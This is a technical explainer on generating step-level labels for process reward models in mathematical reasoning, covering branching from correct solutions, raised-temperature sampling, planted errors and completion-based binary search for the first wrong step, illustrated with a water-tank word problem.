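# Labelling the first wrong step in a language model's reasoning by branching from a correct solution

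## What a step label says and why the first error matters

Large language models usually work through a mathematical problem in writing, step by step, before they give an answer. We can judge the result by comparing the answer with a known one or by checking each step. A process reward model (PRM), normally a language model with further training, automates the step-by-step check by scoring every step of a solution. Training one requires many solutions with a label on each step, and people who can check hard mathematics in such detail are slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to label steps without human annotators. One method starts from a solution that reached the right answer. A model continues it differently from some intermediate point, a program checks which continuations end in a wrong answer, and a further procedure finds the first wrong step in a failed continuation.

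Take, as an example, a word problem about a 240-litre tank that fills at 15 litres a minute. After 10 minutes, the tank starts leaking 5 litres a minute. How many minutes does it take to fill in total?

| Step | Correct solution | Failed branch A | Failed branch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 × 10 = 150 litres are in | same | same |
| 2 | 240 − 150 = 90 litres remain | same | net rate is 15 − 5 = 10 litres a minute |
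| 3 | net rate is 15 − 5 = 10 litres a minute | rate is 15 + 5 = 20 litres a minute (first error) | 240 − 150 = 90 litres remain |
| 4 | 90 ÷ 10 = 9 more minutes | 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5 more minutes | 90 ÷ 10 = 9 more minutes |
| 5 | 10 + 9 = 19 minutes in all | 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 minutes in all | 9 minutes in all (first error) |

A *step* is one unit of a written solution, usually a line or a sentence, that a reader can judge separately. A *prefix* is the problem plus the first few steps. A *branch* is an alternative continuation that a model writes from a prefix of the correct solution, and the *branch point* is the last step the two share, which is step 2 for A and step 1 for B. A *completion*, which many papers call a rollout, is a continuation from a prefix to a final answer, written to test that prefix. The *first error* is the earliest step that is false or does not follow from the steps before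 it. Branch A's first error comes right after the branch point, where it adds the leak to the inflow. Branch B calculates the net rate before the remaining volume, which is harmless, and its first error comes at the end, where it leaves out the first ten minutes.

### Rewarding the answer and scoring the steps

An outcome reward gives the whole solution one mark based on its final answer, while a process reward marks each step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) says that a learner under outcome supervision observes every step and the final result, and that process supervision adds a 0 or 1 for the validity of each step. In branch B, only one of the five steps is wrong, but the outcome mark would be "wrong" whichever step contained the error.

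Working out which step caused a wrong answer is the credit assignment problem. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argued in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that it is worst on hard problems, where most sampled solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so marking one more as wrong adds little information. Some common reinforcement learning methods train a model by comparing the rewards for several of its own attempts at the same problem. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that if every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from the group.

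Outcome rewards also accept bad reasoning when the answer happens to be right. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Among solutions with the right answer, annotators found a faulty step in 12.4 per cent for the best method trained on final answers alone, and in 3.8 per cent for the best process-based method. The annotators disagreed so often that the ranges around the two figures overlap. For *ProcessBench*, a larger count, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for the earliest error in solutions by twelve open models. Of the solutions with right answers, 3.5 per cent contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8 per cent on the competition problems of the MATH dataset, and 32.2 and 51.8 per cent on two Olympiad-level sets. Those models are now old and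 the rates have probably changed, but the rise with difficulty held for every model in the sample. Because only the answer is known to be correct, any method that starts from a "correct solution" relies on the assumption that the steps are correct too.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the uses of PRMs into test-time use and training. In the simplest test-time use, a model writes N solutions and the PRM scores them to select the best. This requires combining each solution's step scores into a single number. Lightman's group multiplied them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct, while *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) took the lowest. With 256 solutions to choose from, the *Math-Shepherd* PRM picked a right answer for 93.3 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 92.6 per cent for an outcome-trained scorer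 and 88.2 per cent for a majority vote.

A PRM can also guide a model as it generates a solution. The model proposes several next steps, the PRM scores each resulting prefix, and the search continues only from the best. In training, the scores serve as rewards after each step. Math-Shepherd used these step rewards to raise the GSM8K accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent. Training with a single reward at the end of each solution raised it to 81.8 per cent.

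### Two things that "correct" can mean

A label that calls a step correct may mean that the step is valid: it is true and follows from what came before. It may also mean that the right answer is still within reach. The second meaning concerns the *prefix value*, the probability that a given model, the *completer*, reaches the right answer from there:

V(t) = Pr(final answer is correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

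*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the process reward as exactly this probability and does not use a separate label for whether the step is correct. Math-Shepherd had similarly defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. This definition is practical because a computer can estimate V(t) by sampling completions and counting how many end in the known answer, while there is no similarly easy test for whether a step is valid.

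The tank problem shows that a step's estimated value can be a poor guide to whether the step is valid. Step 3 of branch A is false because it adds the rates, but a strong completer may continue, "but a leak takes water out, so the rate is 10", and reach the correct answer, 19. If three completions in eight do this, the estimated value is 3/8, and a labeller who accepts any step from which at least one completion succeeds will mark the false step correct. In the correct solution, the first two steps are valid and leave 90 litres to go. If a weak completer continues from step 2 and adds the rates in all eight completions, it will answer 14.5 every time. The estimated value will then be zero, and the same labeller will mark a valid step wrong.

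Changing the completer changes a step's value but not its validity. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue against completion labels because correctness belongs to the reasoning and should not depend on who continues it. When they compared such labels with human judgements of the same steps, using seven different models, the two agreed on only 61 to 67 per cent of steps. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) distinguish a PRM, which judges the current step, from a value model, which predicts future success. They argue that training a PRM on completion labels is partly training a value model.

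The literature often conflates whether a step is wrong with whether the solution can still reach the right answer. Uesato's annotators marked a step as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if no one could reach the right solution without undoing it. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) goes further and assumes that a solution which enters a wrong state can no longer reach the right answer. It can then multiply the chances of avoiding a wrong state at each step and treat the product as the probability of success. The assumption fails whenever a model completing the solution notices an earlier error and corrects it.

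None of this makes prefix value a bad thing to know. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, argued that a search which must decide where to continue needs the chance of success more than a verdict on the steps so far. They also showed that outcome labels are enough to learn it. Copy the final 0 or 1 of each sampled solution onto all its prefixes, and train a model to predict these copies with the least squared error. For any prefix, the best prediction is the average of the labels it received:

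(solutions through this prefix that end right) ÷ (all solutions through this prefix)

That fraction estimates the prefix value. In the Game of 24, a puzzle where four numbers must be combined to make 24, a search with their model solved 78.7 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for the same generator without search.

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, trained one model to score both validity and value, and ranked prefixes by a weighted sum of the two scores. In their tests, a scorer trained on validity was better at catching errors early in a solution, one trained on value was better late, and the combination beat both throughout. So the right target depends on the use, and for finding the first wrong step it is validity. Completions are evidence of validity, but the completer's strengths and weaknesses distort that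 evidence.

### Why labels stop at the first error

Step 4 of branch A divides 90 by 20 and gets 4.5. The division is right and follows from step 3, but because of an earlier error, the result doesn't describe the tank in the problem. Whether to call such a step correct is a matter of convention, so Zheng and Zhang's ProcessBench only requires finding the earliest error.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, call the correctness of such later steps ill-defined and attach the label to the prefix instead. Let y(t) be 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 if they do not. Adding steps cannot take the error out of the text, so

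y(t + 1) ≥ y(t)

The label can go from 0 to 1 but never back. For branch A the labels are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and for branch B they are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The complete solution has the same label as its last step, which is also the largest label. Prefix value, by contrast, falls when a solution takes a valid but unpromising step, and can rise again when a later step fixes the problem.

A consequence is that the position of the first error contains everything the labels have to tell. Five steps with independent labels would allow 32 patterns. Under the rule there are six, one for each possible first error and one for none. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write the training target accordingly. If r(t) is the probability the PRM gives to step t being correct, the probability that the first error falls at step 3 is

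r(1) × r(2) × (1 − r(3))

Steps 4 and 5 do not enter.

Papers differ in how they treat the steps after the first error. Uesato's team marked all of them incorrect. Lightman's annotators, who labelled about 800,000 steps by hand for the dataset PRM800K, stopped at the first wrong one. Lightman's team said this simplified the comparison with outcome supervision and kept the human labelling costs of the two similar. Zhang's team deleted the later steps from its training data to avoid confusing the model. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, labels the later steps individually. A step counts as an error if it builds on the earlier mistake, and as correct if it retracts the mistake or doesn't rely on it. Gan's group also lets a solution become valid again after an error, which suits models that revise their own work.

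The first error can come before the first step that looks wrong. Suppose a solver lets *t* stand for the total filling time and writes 150 + 10*t* = 240. The equation looks reasonable, but it holds only if *t* is the time after the leak starts. The error becomes visible only when the solver gets *t* = 9, which is too short to be the total time because ten minutes had passed before the leak started. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the origin of an error from its exposure, and warn that a checker who reads forwards and stops at the first suspicious step may well name the exposure instead of the origin.

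Locating the first error is also harder than judging steps in general. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) gave several models 100 synthetic solutions of seven to ten steps. Gemini 3.1 scored 94.1 per cent at classifying steps as valid or invalid and 82.5 per cent at identifying the first invalid one. GPT-5 scored 86.6 and 57.5 per cent. Part of the gap arises because wrongly flagging one valid step before the error is enough to get the location wrong.

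### From a correct solution to a labelled error

The labelling procedure starts with a problem whose answer is known and a solution that reaches it. A model samples new continuations from one or more prefixes of that solution, and a program discards those that end in the known answer. Each remaining branch must contain an error, unless the answer key is wrong, and if the shared prefix is valid, the error comes after the branch point. The procedure then locates the first error, either by sampling completions from successive points along the branch or by comparing the branch with the correct solution. After some cleaning, the steps before the first error count as valid and the step containing it counts as wrong. Developers can train a process reward model (PRM) on these labels, or train the reasoning model directly to prefer the right step to the wrong one.

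The name "contrastive process supervision" describes a family of methods, not a procedure from a single paper. Its parts come from work on scoring candidate steps, on labelling by sampled completions and on training with preferences between steps. Chi and Wang's method belongs to this family but doesn't use sampled branches. It takes a correct chain of formal logic, corrupts one step, recomputes everything after it, and uses a symbolic prover or a rule check to confirm that the corrupted step is invalid. The position of the error is therefore known from the start, but the errors come from templates, which may miss many of the mistakes that models make. Sampled branches contain a model's own mistakes, but at unknown positions.

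Branch A is the easy case because its error comes directly after the branch point. The correct solution and branch A therefore give a *matched pair*, a correct and an incorrect next step after the same prefix ("15 − 5 = 10" and "15 + 5 = 20"). In branch B, the first error comes four steps after the branch point. A labeller who blamed the first step that differs from the correct solution would mark a valid subtraction as wrong and miss the real mistake at the end.

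## Sampling failed branches from a correct solution

Branches A and B of the tank problem were given, but developers need thousands of such failures to train a PRM. They have to decide where the correct solution comes from, which prefix a model should continue, how to get the model to produce wrong answers, and which of the resulting branches to keep.

### Where the correct solution comes from

Some datasets include a worked solution for every problem. In *GRACE*, Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023) used such solutions to train a discriminator, a PRM that ranks candidate next steps after the same prefix. GSM8K had human-written solutions, but four of their six tasks came with only final answers, so they had GPT-3.5-turbo write the steps. Their model attempted each problem from the beginning instead of branching from the middle of a solution, so the only prefix it shared with the reference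 solution was the problem itself.

A model can also supply its own correct solutions if the answers are known. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Step-Controlled DPO*. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of texts to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. The researchers wanted pairs that differ only from a chosen step onwards. They started with a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on 81,000 solutions that alternate between prose and program code. The model attempted each of the 15,000 training problems in GSM8K and MATH until it had at least one right and one wrong answer, or had made 100 attempts. A solution that corrects itself contains a wrong step, so the researchers rejected right-answer solutions containing strings such as "error" or "apologies". About 13,000 problems produced a usable pair, and the right-answer solutions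 became the starting points for branches.

From then on, the method treats every step of those solutions as valid. Lu and colleagues checked this on a random sample of 87 solutions with right answers and found that two of the 369 steps, about 0.5 per cent, were wrong. This rate is low, but the conditions were favourable because the model had trained on the same problem sets and program code did much of the arithmetic. The sample is also small. If two of the 87 solutions were faulty, the true share of faulty solutions could be as high as about 8 per cent.

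Other studies found mistakes in a larger share of solutions with right answers. Khalifa and colleagues asked people to check solutions to 200 GSM8K problems that their model had answered correctly without any guidance, and 9.0 per cent contained a major mistake. Zheng and colleagues found errors in a third to a half of the right-answer solutions in ProcessBench's Olympiad-level sets. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge every step of 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to problems from the DAPO mathematics training set. The judge found at least one wrong step in 194 of the 388 solutions with right answers. Automatic judges make mistakes, so the exact share is uncertain, but it is far higher than two in 87.

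Despite the audit's small size, *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cited Step-Controlled DPO for the claim that most steps in correct solutions are accurate, and used all such steps without further filtering. This is probably fine on easy problems, but on hard ones developers should check the solutions before branching from them, or branch early, because a wrong step in the correct solution doesn't affect a branch that starts before it.

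### Choosing the branch point

Lu and colleagues picked a random intermediate step. The choice matters because an early branch point leaves more room for something to go wrong. Suppose that each new step has the same chance *e* of being the first error, provided nothing has gone wrong yet, and that the model never repairs a mistake. A branch with *n* new steps then fails with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

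If *e* is 10 per cent, a branch from step 1 of the tank solution, with four steps to go, fails 34 per cent of the time, and the error could be in any of those four steps. A branch from step 4 fails only 10 per cent of the time, so it takes ten attempts on average to get a failure, but the error must be in the one remaining step.

In real solutions, the risk varies more from step to step. Many steps are routine, and a few decide the outcome. One way to look for the decisive steps with little compute is to measure entropy, which is how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens (words or parts of words). *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) tested this on 500 problems from MATH. For each problem, the experimenters took one solution and chose five positions where entropy jumped sharply and five where it barely changed. They then resampled the rest of the solution 16 times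 from each position. Continuations from the sharp jumps diverged much more in both text and conclusions.

But completions can diverge in wording even where the answer is settled. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) takes one correct solution of 67,000 characters and estimates the prefix value at each of its 128 line breaks from 16 completions. Six of the ten positions selected by entropy were in the later part of the solution, where every completion already reached the right answer and the model was uncertain only about interchangeable wording. The paper's own rule, which selects positions where the model's belief shifts, chose ten positions in the first 26 per cent of the text, where the prefix value moved between 0.62 and 1.00. This is a single case, chosen as an illustration, but it shows how a labeller could use most of its samples at positions where the model almost never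 fails.

For that reason, *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026) uses entropy only to rank candidate positions. It then holds the chosen prefix fixed, resamples what follows, and compares the outcomes within the group that shares that exact prefix. *BRIAR* (2026) uses outcomes to choose the position as well. Both are methods for reinforcement learning, where, as in labelling, a prefix is useful only if some continuations succeed and others fail. If *p* is the estimated share of successes after a prefix, BRIAR scores the prefix by

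p(1 − p) + a bonus for uncertainty about p

The product is largest when *p* is one half and zero when all continuations succeed or all fail. The bonus directs some sampling to prefixes with few completions so far.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a finer search, for single tokens that sharply change the chance of success. The search repeatedly splits the solution in half and estimates the prefix value at each split. It finds every such token if the prefix value nearly always moves in one direction, but can miss some if the value rises and falls. The method then pairs a token that raises the chance of success with one that lowers it after the same prefix, without checking whether the reasoning is valid.

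Choosing branch points at random is less efficient than any of these, but it covers routine steps as well as difficult ones, and a PRM will have to score both.

### Getting the model to fail

The simplest way to get failed solutions is ordinary sampling. Khalifa and colleagues sampled each token from the model's 50 most likely, kept only the solutions with wrong answers, and collected about 100,000 of them per task. Wrong answers were easy to get from the models of 2023. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, one of the models they used, solved only 12.9 per cent of GSM8K problems when always choosing the most likely token.

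A better model fails less often, and raising the temperature is one way to get more failures. A language model gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*, and the temperature *T* controls how strongly the scores affect the choice:

probability of token i ∝ exp(zᵢ / T)

A token that leads a rival by three points is 20 times as likely to appear at temperature 1, and 8.5 times as likely at 1.4. In a pilot study, Lu and colleagues found that their model's accuracy was fairly stable between temperatures of 0 and 1 and got worse above 1. Their procedure for producing a failed branch uses this:

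1. Take a solution with the right answer and pick a random intermediate step.
2. Give the model the problem and the solution up to and including that step.
3. Sample the next step at a temperature of 1.1, and raise the temperature by 0.05 for each further step, up to 1.4.
4. If the final answer is right, sample again from the same prefix. Stop at the first wrong answer.

The temperature was raised gradually because, in an earlier attempt with a constant high temperature, mistakes piled up until the model wrote garbled strings of characters. Each unlikely token becomes part of the text that the model continues, which makes another unlikely token more probable. Garbled text is useless for training because it contains no mistake in reasoning, and the answer check can't screen it out because a garbled solution doesn't reach the right answer either. Starting at 1.1 made garbled text less frequent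 while still producing more errors than normal sampling.

Most branches never get near the ceiling, because only the seventh new step reaches 1.4. If branch B had come from this procedure, the model would have written its four new steps at 1.10, 1.15, 1.20 and 1.25. The schedule disturbs the first new step least, which pushes the first error away from the branch point and is a drawback for anyone who wants the error to come immediately.

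For their main 7-billion-parameter model, they collected about 6,000 branch pairs from GSM8K and 12,000 from MATH. In each pair, the rest of the correct solution is the better text and the failed continuation is the worse one. Mixing these with ordinary pairs of complete solutions raised accuracy more than using ordinary pairs alone.

### Which branches to keep, and what they prove

The basic filter keeps a branch if its final answer differs from the known one. Developers also need to remove branches that are garbled or stop before giving an answer, because these may fail without containing a false step.

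What remains supports a limited conclusion. Suppose a branch shares its first *k* steps with the correct solution and has *m* steps in total. If the shared steps are valid, the known answer is right and the program has read the final answer correctly, the position *F* of the first error satisfies

k + 1 ≤ F ≤ m

For branch A, *k* is 2 and *F* is 3, the earliest position possible. For branch B, *k* is 1 and *F* is 5, the latest possible. Both branches failed the same test, and a program cannot determine from their wrong answers, 14.5 and 9, whether *F* is at the earliest or the latest position.

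Late errors like branch B's need not be rare. With the 10 per cent risk per step assumed above, the first error in a failed four-step branch falls on the first new step in 29 per cent of cases and on the last in 21 per cent. The abstract of Step-Controlled DPO says that its samples start making errors "at a specified step", which the procedure does not guarantee. In the body of the paper, Lu and colleagues more carefully describe the new steps as the ones "with possible errors", and argue that narrowing the range of steps that might contain the error makes each step in that range more likely to be wrong.

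Labelling every step of a failed continuation as wrong would mislabel any correct steps in it. In the wrong-answer solutions that Xie, Zhao and colleagues examined, the automatic judge called 1,622 of 3,252 steps correct, about half. Those were complete solutions, so some of the correct steps came before the point where a branch might have started, but a branch that goes wrong late also contains correct steps.

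The conclusion fails if the prefix contains an error. Suppose the second step of a solution to the tank problem reads "240 − 150 = 80 litres remain", but a later step divides 90 by 10 and the solution arrives at 19 minutes, which passes the answer check. A branch from step 2 could use the 80 litres, divide by 10 to get 8 minutes, and answer 18. Every step after the branch point follows from the steps before it, and the first error is in the shared prefix, so a procedure that searches only the new steps would have to label a valid step as wrong.

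A judge can't always find a wrong step in a complete solution with a wrong answer. In the study of Qwen3-8B, the judge found none in 18 of 609 such solutions, or about 3 per cent. The judge may have missed the error, or the answer key may have been wrong. Such cases are few, but a labeller that is required to find an error in every failed branch will invent one in them.

Discarding branches with right answers also loses examples of wrong steps that do not change the final answer. Half of the right-answer solutions in the same study contained such a step. A PRM trained only on failed branches has less chance to learn that these steps are wrong.

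### Planting the error instead

A developer who plants the error in a valid solution doesn't have to search for it. Chi and Wang, who do this in formal logic, build a correct chain backwards from a target conclusion, with a symbolic prover testing every link, and then choose a step *k* to corrupt. The corrupted chain has to meet three conditions:

- All steps before *k* are identical in the two chains.
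- Step *k* is invalid given the starting facts and the steps before it.
- All steps after *k* follow from the corrupted result, as if it were true.

The last condition makes the error spread through the chain as a real one would. The prover tests the second condition by trying to derive the corrupted conclusion from the original prefix. If it succeeds, the sample is thrown out, because a conclusion that follows from the prefix is not an error. A language model then translates both chains into English, using the same names, background story and wording for each fact. It also avoids words like "wrong" and "invalid", which would reveal the label.

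In one example, the last step uses a rule that exactly one of two statements about a character named London is true: London grew up near a coast, or London learned to navigate by sound. Earlier steps established that London grew up far from any coast, so the correct chain concludes that London learned to navigate by sound. The corrupted step treats "exactly one" as "both or neither" and concludes that London did not. Confusions of this kind between "and", "or" and "exactly one" make up 54 per cent of the 20,000 training examples.

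Outcome checks would miss the error in another example. A baker called Monkey Buns often seems gloomy, and a rule implies from this that either he makes animal-shaped pastries and baking brings him joy, or neither is true. The correct chain first establishes that he makes such pastries, then concludes that baking brings him joy. The corrupted chain draws the same conclusion without establishing that he makes the pastries. It still reaches the correct final statement, that he never took over the family bakery, so a filter that keeps only wrong answers would discard it.

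Whether this is an error depends on how much a single step may leave out. The prover could derive the missing fact from what the chain had already established, so the conclusion follows from the prefix. Chi and Wang therefore check such cases with a separate rule about the order in which facts must appear. They also count repeating an established conclusion as an error, although the definition used so far would not. These repetitions make up 5.9 per cent of the training set.

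They trained PRMs on the planted errors and used them to pick one of eight solutions to each problem from seven logical reasoning benchmarks. Compared with using the untrained model to pick, this raised the average score from 0.528 to 0.591 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.567 to 0.615 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The best PRM trained on other data reached 0.575 for Llama and 0.610 for Qwen, so the advantage over existing data is small for Qwen. For Llama, the comparison with a majority vote is unclear. The paper reports an average of 0.574 for the vote, but the seven scores it lists average 0.609, which is higher than the PRM's 0.591.

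The training transferred weakly to mathematics. On ProcessBench, the Llama model's score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 out of 100 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000, which is still too low for practical use.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Khalifa and colleagues rejected planting errors. They reported, without giving figures, that altering reference steps with a fixed set of edits did not help their discriminator, because the altered steps were too easy to spot and didn't resemble the model's own mistakes. If every false step has an odd number or a broken phrase, a discriminator can learn to detect the edits and ignore the reasoning.

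Xu and colleagues got better results with a different editor, the model that wrote the correct solution. They asked it to change about ten tokens of a step, for example by altering a number, swapping two terms or leaving one out. They chose these edits to match common failures. By their count, about 75 per cent of Qwen2-7B's errors were slips inside a step, such as miscalculations and wrong substitutions. Training Qwen2-7B to prefer the original steps to the edited ones raised its accuracy on MATH from 52.2 per cent to about 58 per cent. Training on sampled pairs of right and wrong solutions also gave about 58 per cent, and combining the two methods gave 59.9 per cent.

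This doesn't refute the earlier finding. *GRACE* made mechanical changes to reference solutions to train a discriminator, whereas Xu's group had a model edit its own text to improve that model's answers. Training on edited steps may make a solver more careful with numbers even if those steps poorly represent the errors a PRM will encounter. Xu's group also assumed that almost any change to a number or symbol breaks the step, without the proof a symbolic checker provides.

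The most direct evidence on realism comes from Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained small models on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles, with planted errors followed by an admission of the mistake and a correction. They based the planted multiplication errors on slips that models make. When they generated 10,000 candidates for each case, the model's exact error was among them at least 95 per cent of the time. Yet Gemma-3, with 1 billion parameters, recognised 83 per cent of planted multiplication errors and only 20 per cent of those that a model had made by itself. A version of Qwen2.5 did better on multiplication, at 100 and 78 per cent, but on Sudoku it recognised 94 per cent of planted errors and only 8 per cent of the model-made ones.

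So planting the right types of error was not enough. A model makes errors in contexts where it assigns the wrong continuation a high probability, while a planted error can appear anywhere. The experiment tested whether models detect errors while generating text, so its figures may not apply to a separate PRM, but a PRM trained on planted errors would likewise be used on errors that models make themselves. Wu and colleagues also asked language models to plant more realistic errors, but the results often looked implausible, or the model acknowledged that it was making a mistake.

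### Realism, control and yield

| | Ordinary sampling | Raised temperature | Planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | the model's own mistakes | mostly the model's own, with some slips it would rarely make; garbled text if too high | depends on the editor; templates miss many natural errors |
| Control | error somewhere after the branch point | same, and the temperature schedule affects where | position and type known, if a check confirms the step is wrong |
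| Yield | falls as the model improves | higher, and adjustable | up to one or more per step of a correct solution |

For a PRM that will score a model's ordinary output, the best default is to sample from that model at its usual temperature, because the PRM then trains on the kinds of mistakes it will later have to catch. If this produces too few failures, a moderately higher temperature makes sense. It is hard to judge from Step-Controlled DPO how a higher temperature affects the realism of the errors, because the paper compared its branches with ordinary pairs of complete solutions, which differ in branch point as well as temperature. Planted errors are most useful where a program can prove that a step is wrong, as a supplement to sampled errors, or as a test set with known error positions.

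Sampling also depends on the difficulty of the problems. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that *N* independent attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt is correct with probability *p*, five attempts have a 94 per cent chance of including both a correct and an incorrect solution when *p* is one half, and a 23 per cent chance when *p* is 0.95. *BRIAR* abandons a problem if its first batch of attempts all agree. Lu and colleagues got no usable pair from roughly 2,000 of 15,000 problems, even with up to 100 attempts at each.

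Sampling more solutions per problem yields more problems with both a right and a wrong answer, but it may not be worth doing. When Xu and colleagues tried it, the trained models got worse. They suspect that the additional problems were extreme ones, which the model almost always solves or almost always fails. A written reference solution helps with the problems the model almost always fails, because the model can continue from a late prefix of the reference, where little remains to be done, instead of having to succeed from the start. A reference doesn't help with the problems the model almost always solves, so the developer has to find harder ones. Harder problems produce more failures, but they are also the ones where solutions with right answers most often contain wrong steps.

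## Locating the error by completing the branch from several points

The wrong answer of a failed branch doesn't show where its first error is. One way to find the error is to cut the branch off after a step, have a completer finish the solution several times from there, and count how many completions reach the known answer. If some do, the prefix is probably sound, and if none do, it probably already contains the error. Repeating the test at other steps narrows down the error's position.

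### The basic test

Suppose the completer writes *K* completions from the prefix that ends with step *t*, and *S(t)* of them reach the known answer. Two kinds of label follow from the count:

soft label(t) = S(t) / K

hard label(t) = 1 if S(t) ≥ 1, and 0 if S(t) = 0

The soft label estimates the prefix value, while the hard label records only whether the completer reached the correct answer at least once. Both labels describe the whole prefix, although datasets attach them to its last step.

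*Math-Shepherd* ran this test on every step of every solution. The solutions came from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on the GSM8K and MATH training problems. Each model generated 15 solutions per problem, and removing duplicates left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. LLemma-7B, an open model for mathematics, then wrote eight completions from each step. At around six steps per solution, this comes to roughly 20 million completions, and the paper lists the amount of computing required among the method's limitations.

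They also found that the completer should already know the problems. When they removed the test questions from a completer's training data, its labels matched human judgements much less closely. This is probably because a completer that struggles with a problem also fails to reach the right answer from valid prefixes.

### Reading off the first error

The simplest rule is to find the first prefix from which no completion succeeds and label its last step as the error. The following table applies this rule to the two failed branches of the tank problem, using invented counts.

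| Prefix ends with | Branch A: successes out of 8 | Hard label | Branch B: successes out of 8 | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| step 1 | 6 | correct | 6 | correct |
| step 2 | 7 | correct | 6 | correct |
| step 3 | 0 | wrong | 7 | correct |
| step 4 | 0 | wrong | 8 | correct |
| step 5 | 0 | wrong | 0 | wrong |

The count drops to zero at step 3 in branch A and at step 5 in branch B, which are the true first errors. So the test doesn't mark step 2 of branch B as an error, since that step differs from the correct solution but is valid. Step 5 already states an answer, so we know its count is zero without sampling. A labeller who trusts the correct solution can also skip the steps each branch shares with it, which leaves two prefixes to test in branch A and three in branch B.

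A count of zero doesn't prove that the right answer is out of reach. If a valid prefix has a value of 0.2, all eight completions fail 17 per cent of the time. *REIN* (2026), which uses the same kind of count to judge whether a whole problem is beyond a model, calculates how high the true success rate could still be when no attempt succeeds. The 95 per cent upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/K)

This gives 31 per cent for 8 attempts, 17 per cent for 16, 9 per cent for 32 and under 5 per cent for 64. Soft labels have a milder form of the same weakness. Three successes in 8 attempts and 12 in 32 give the same fraction, but the second is much more reliable, so *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* keeps both numbers and treats the label as a count of successes in a given number of trials. A count above zero can also mislead, because a completer sometimes repairs an error in the prefix.

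### Halving the search

Testing every step is wasteful if the only goal is to find the first error. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, introduced an algorithm called OmegaPRM that uses binary search instead:

1. Take the part of the failed solution that may contain the first error and test the prefix that ends at its midpoint.
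2. If at least one completion succeeds, continue with the second half. If none does, continue with the first half, which includes the step at the midpoint.
3. Repeat until only one step is left.

In the paper's own example, the search tests the prefixes that end with steps 4, 6 and 7. Their success rates are 0.25, 0.5 and 0, so the first error is at step 7. With *K* completions per test and a solution of *M* steps, the total number of completions grows with *K* × log₂ *M*, whereas testing every step takes about *K* × *M*. For 16 steps and eight completions per test, the search takes four tests and 32 completions, while testing every prefix before the final answer takes 15 tests and 120 completions. On a branch as short as B, the search saves one test.

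OmegaPRM searches a solution until the remaining piece of text is shorter than a sixteenth of the average solution length, rather than splitting the solution at line breaks. Luo and colleagues argued that a PRM doesn't need steps with clear boundaries in meaning. The resulting pieces were about as long as the steps in other datasets, but a piece can start or end in the middle of a sentence, which makes it hard for a person to check the label.

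*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) reused the search alone, applying it to about 553,000 wrong solutions to mathematical problems with images. Its dataset also includes about 180,000 solutions with right answers and marks every step in them as correct, which again assumes that a right answer implies valid steps.

### Keeping the completions in a tree

A binary search produces dozens of completions, and many of them end in a wrong answer. Each of these is a new failed branch with a first error of its own, so throwing it away after counting would be a waste. OmegaPRM stores the completions in a tree. The root is the problem, every other node is a prefix that the search has tested, and each node keeps its completions, its success rate and the number of searches that have started from it. The algorithm works as follows:

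1. Sample eight completions from the problem alone.
2. Select one stored completion from a prefix whose success rate is above 0 and below 1.
3. Run a binary search on that completion, with eight new completions at each tested prefix.
4. Add the tested prefixes that come before the error to the tree, and make their completions available for selection if they include both successes and failures.
5. Go back to step 2 until the problem has had 100 searches or there is nothing left to select.

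The choice in step 2 determines which errors end up in the dataset. For a completion *r* from a prefix *s*, the algorithm adds two scores and picks the completion with the highest total:

Q(s, r) = α^(1 − MC(s)) × β^(length of r / L)

U(s) = c × √(all searches so far) / (1 + searches from s)

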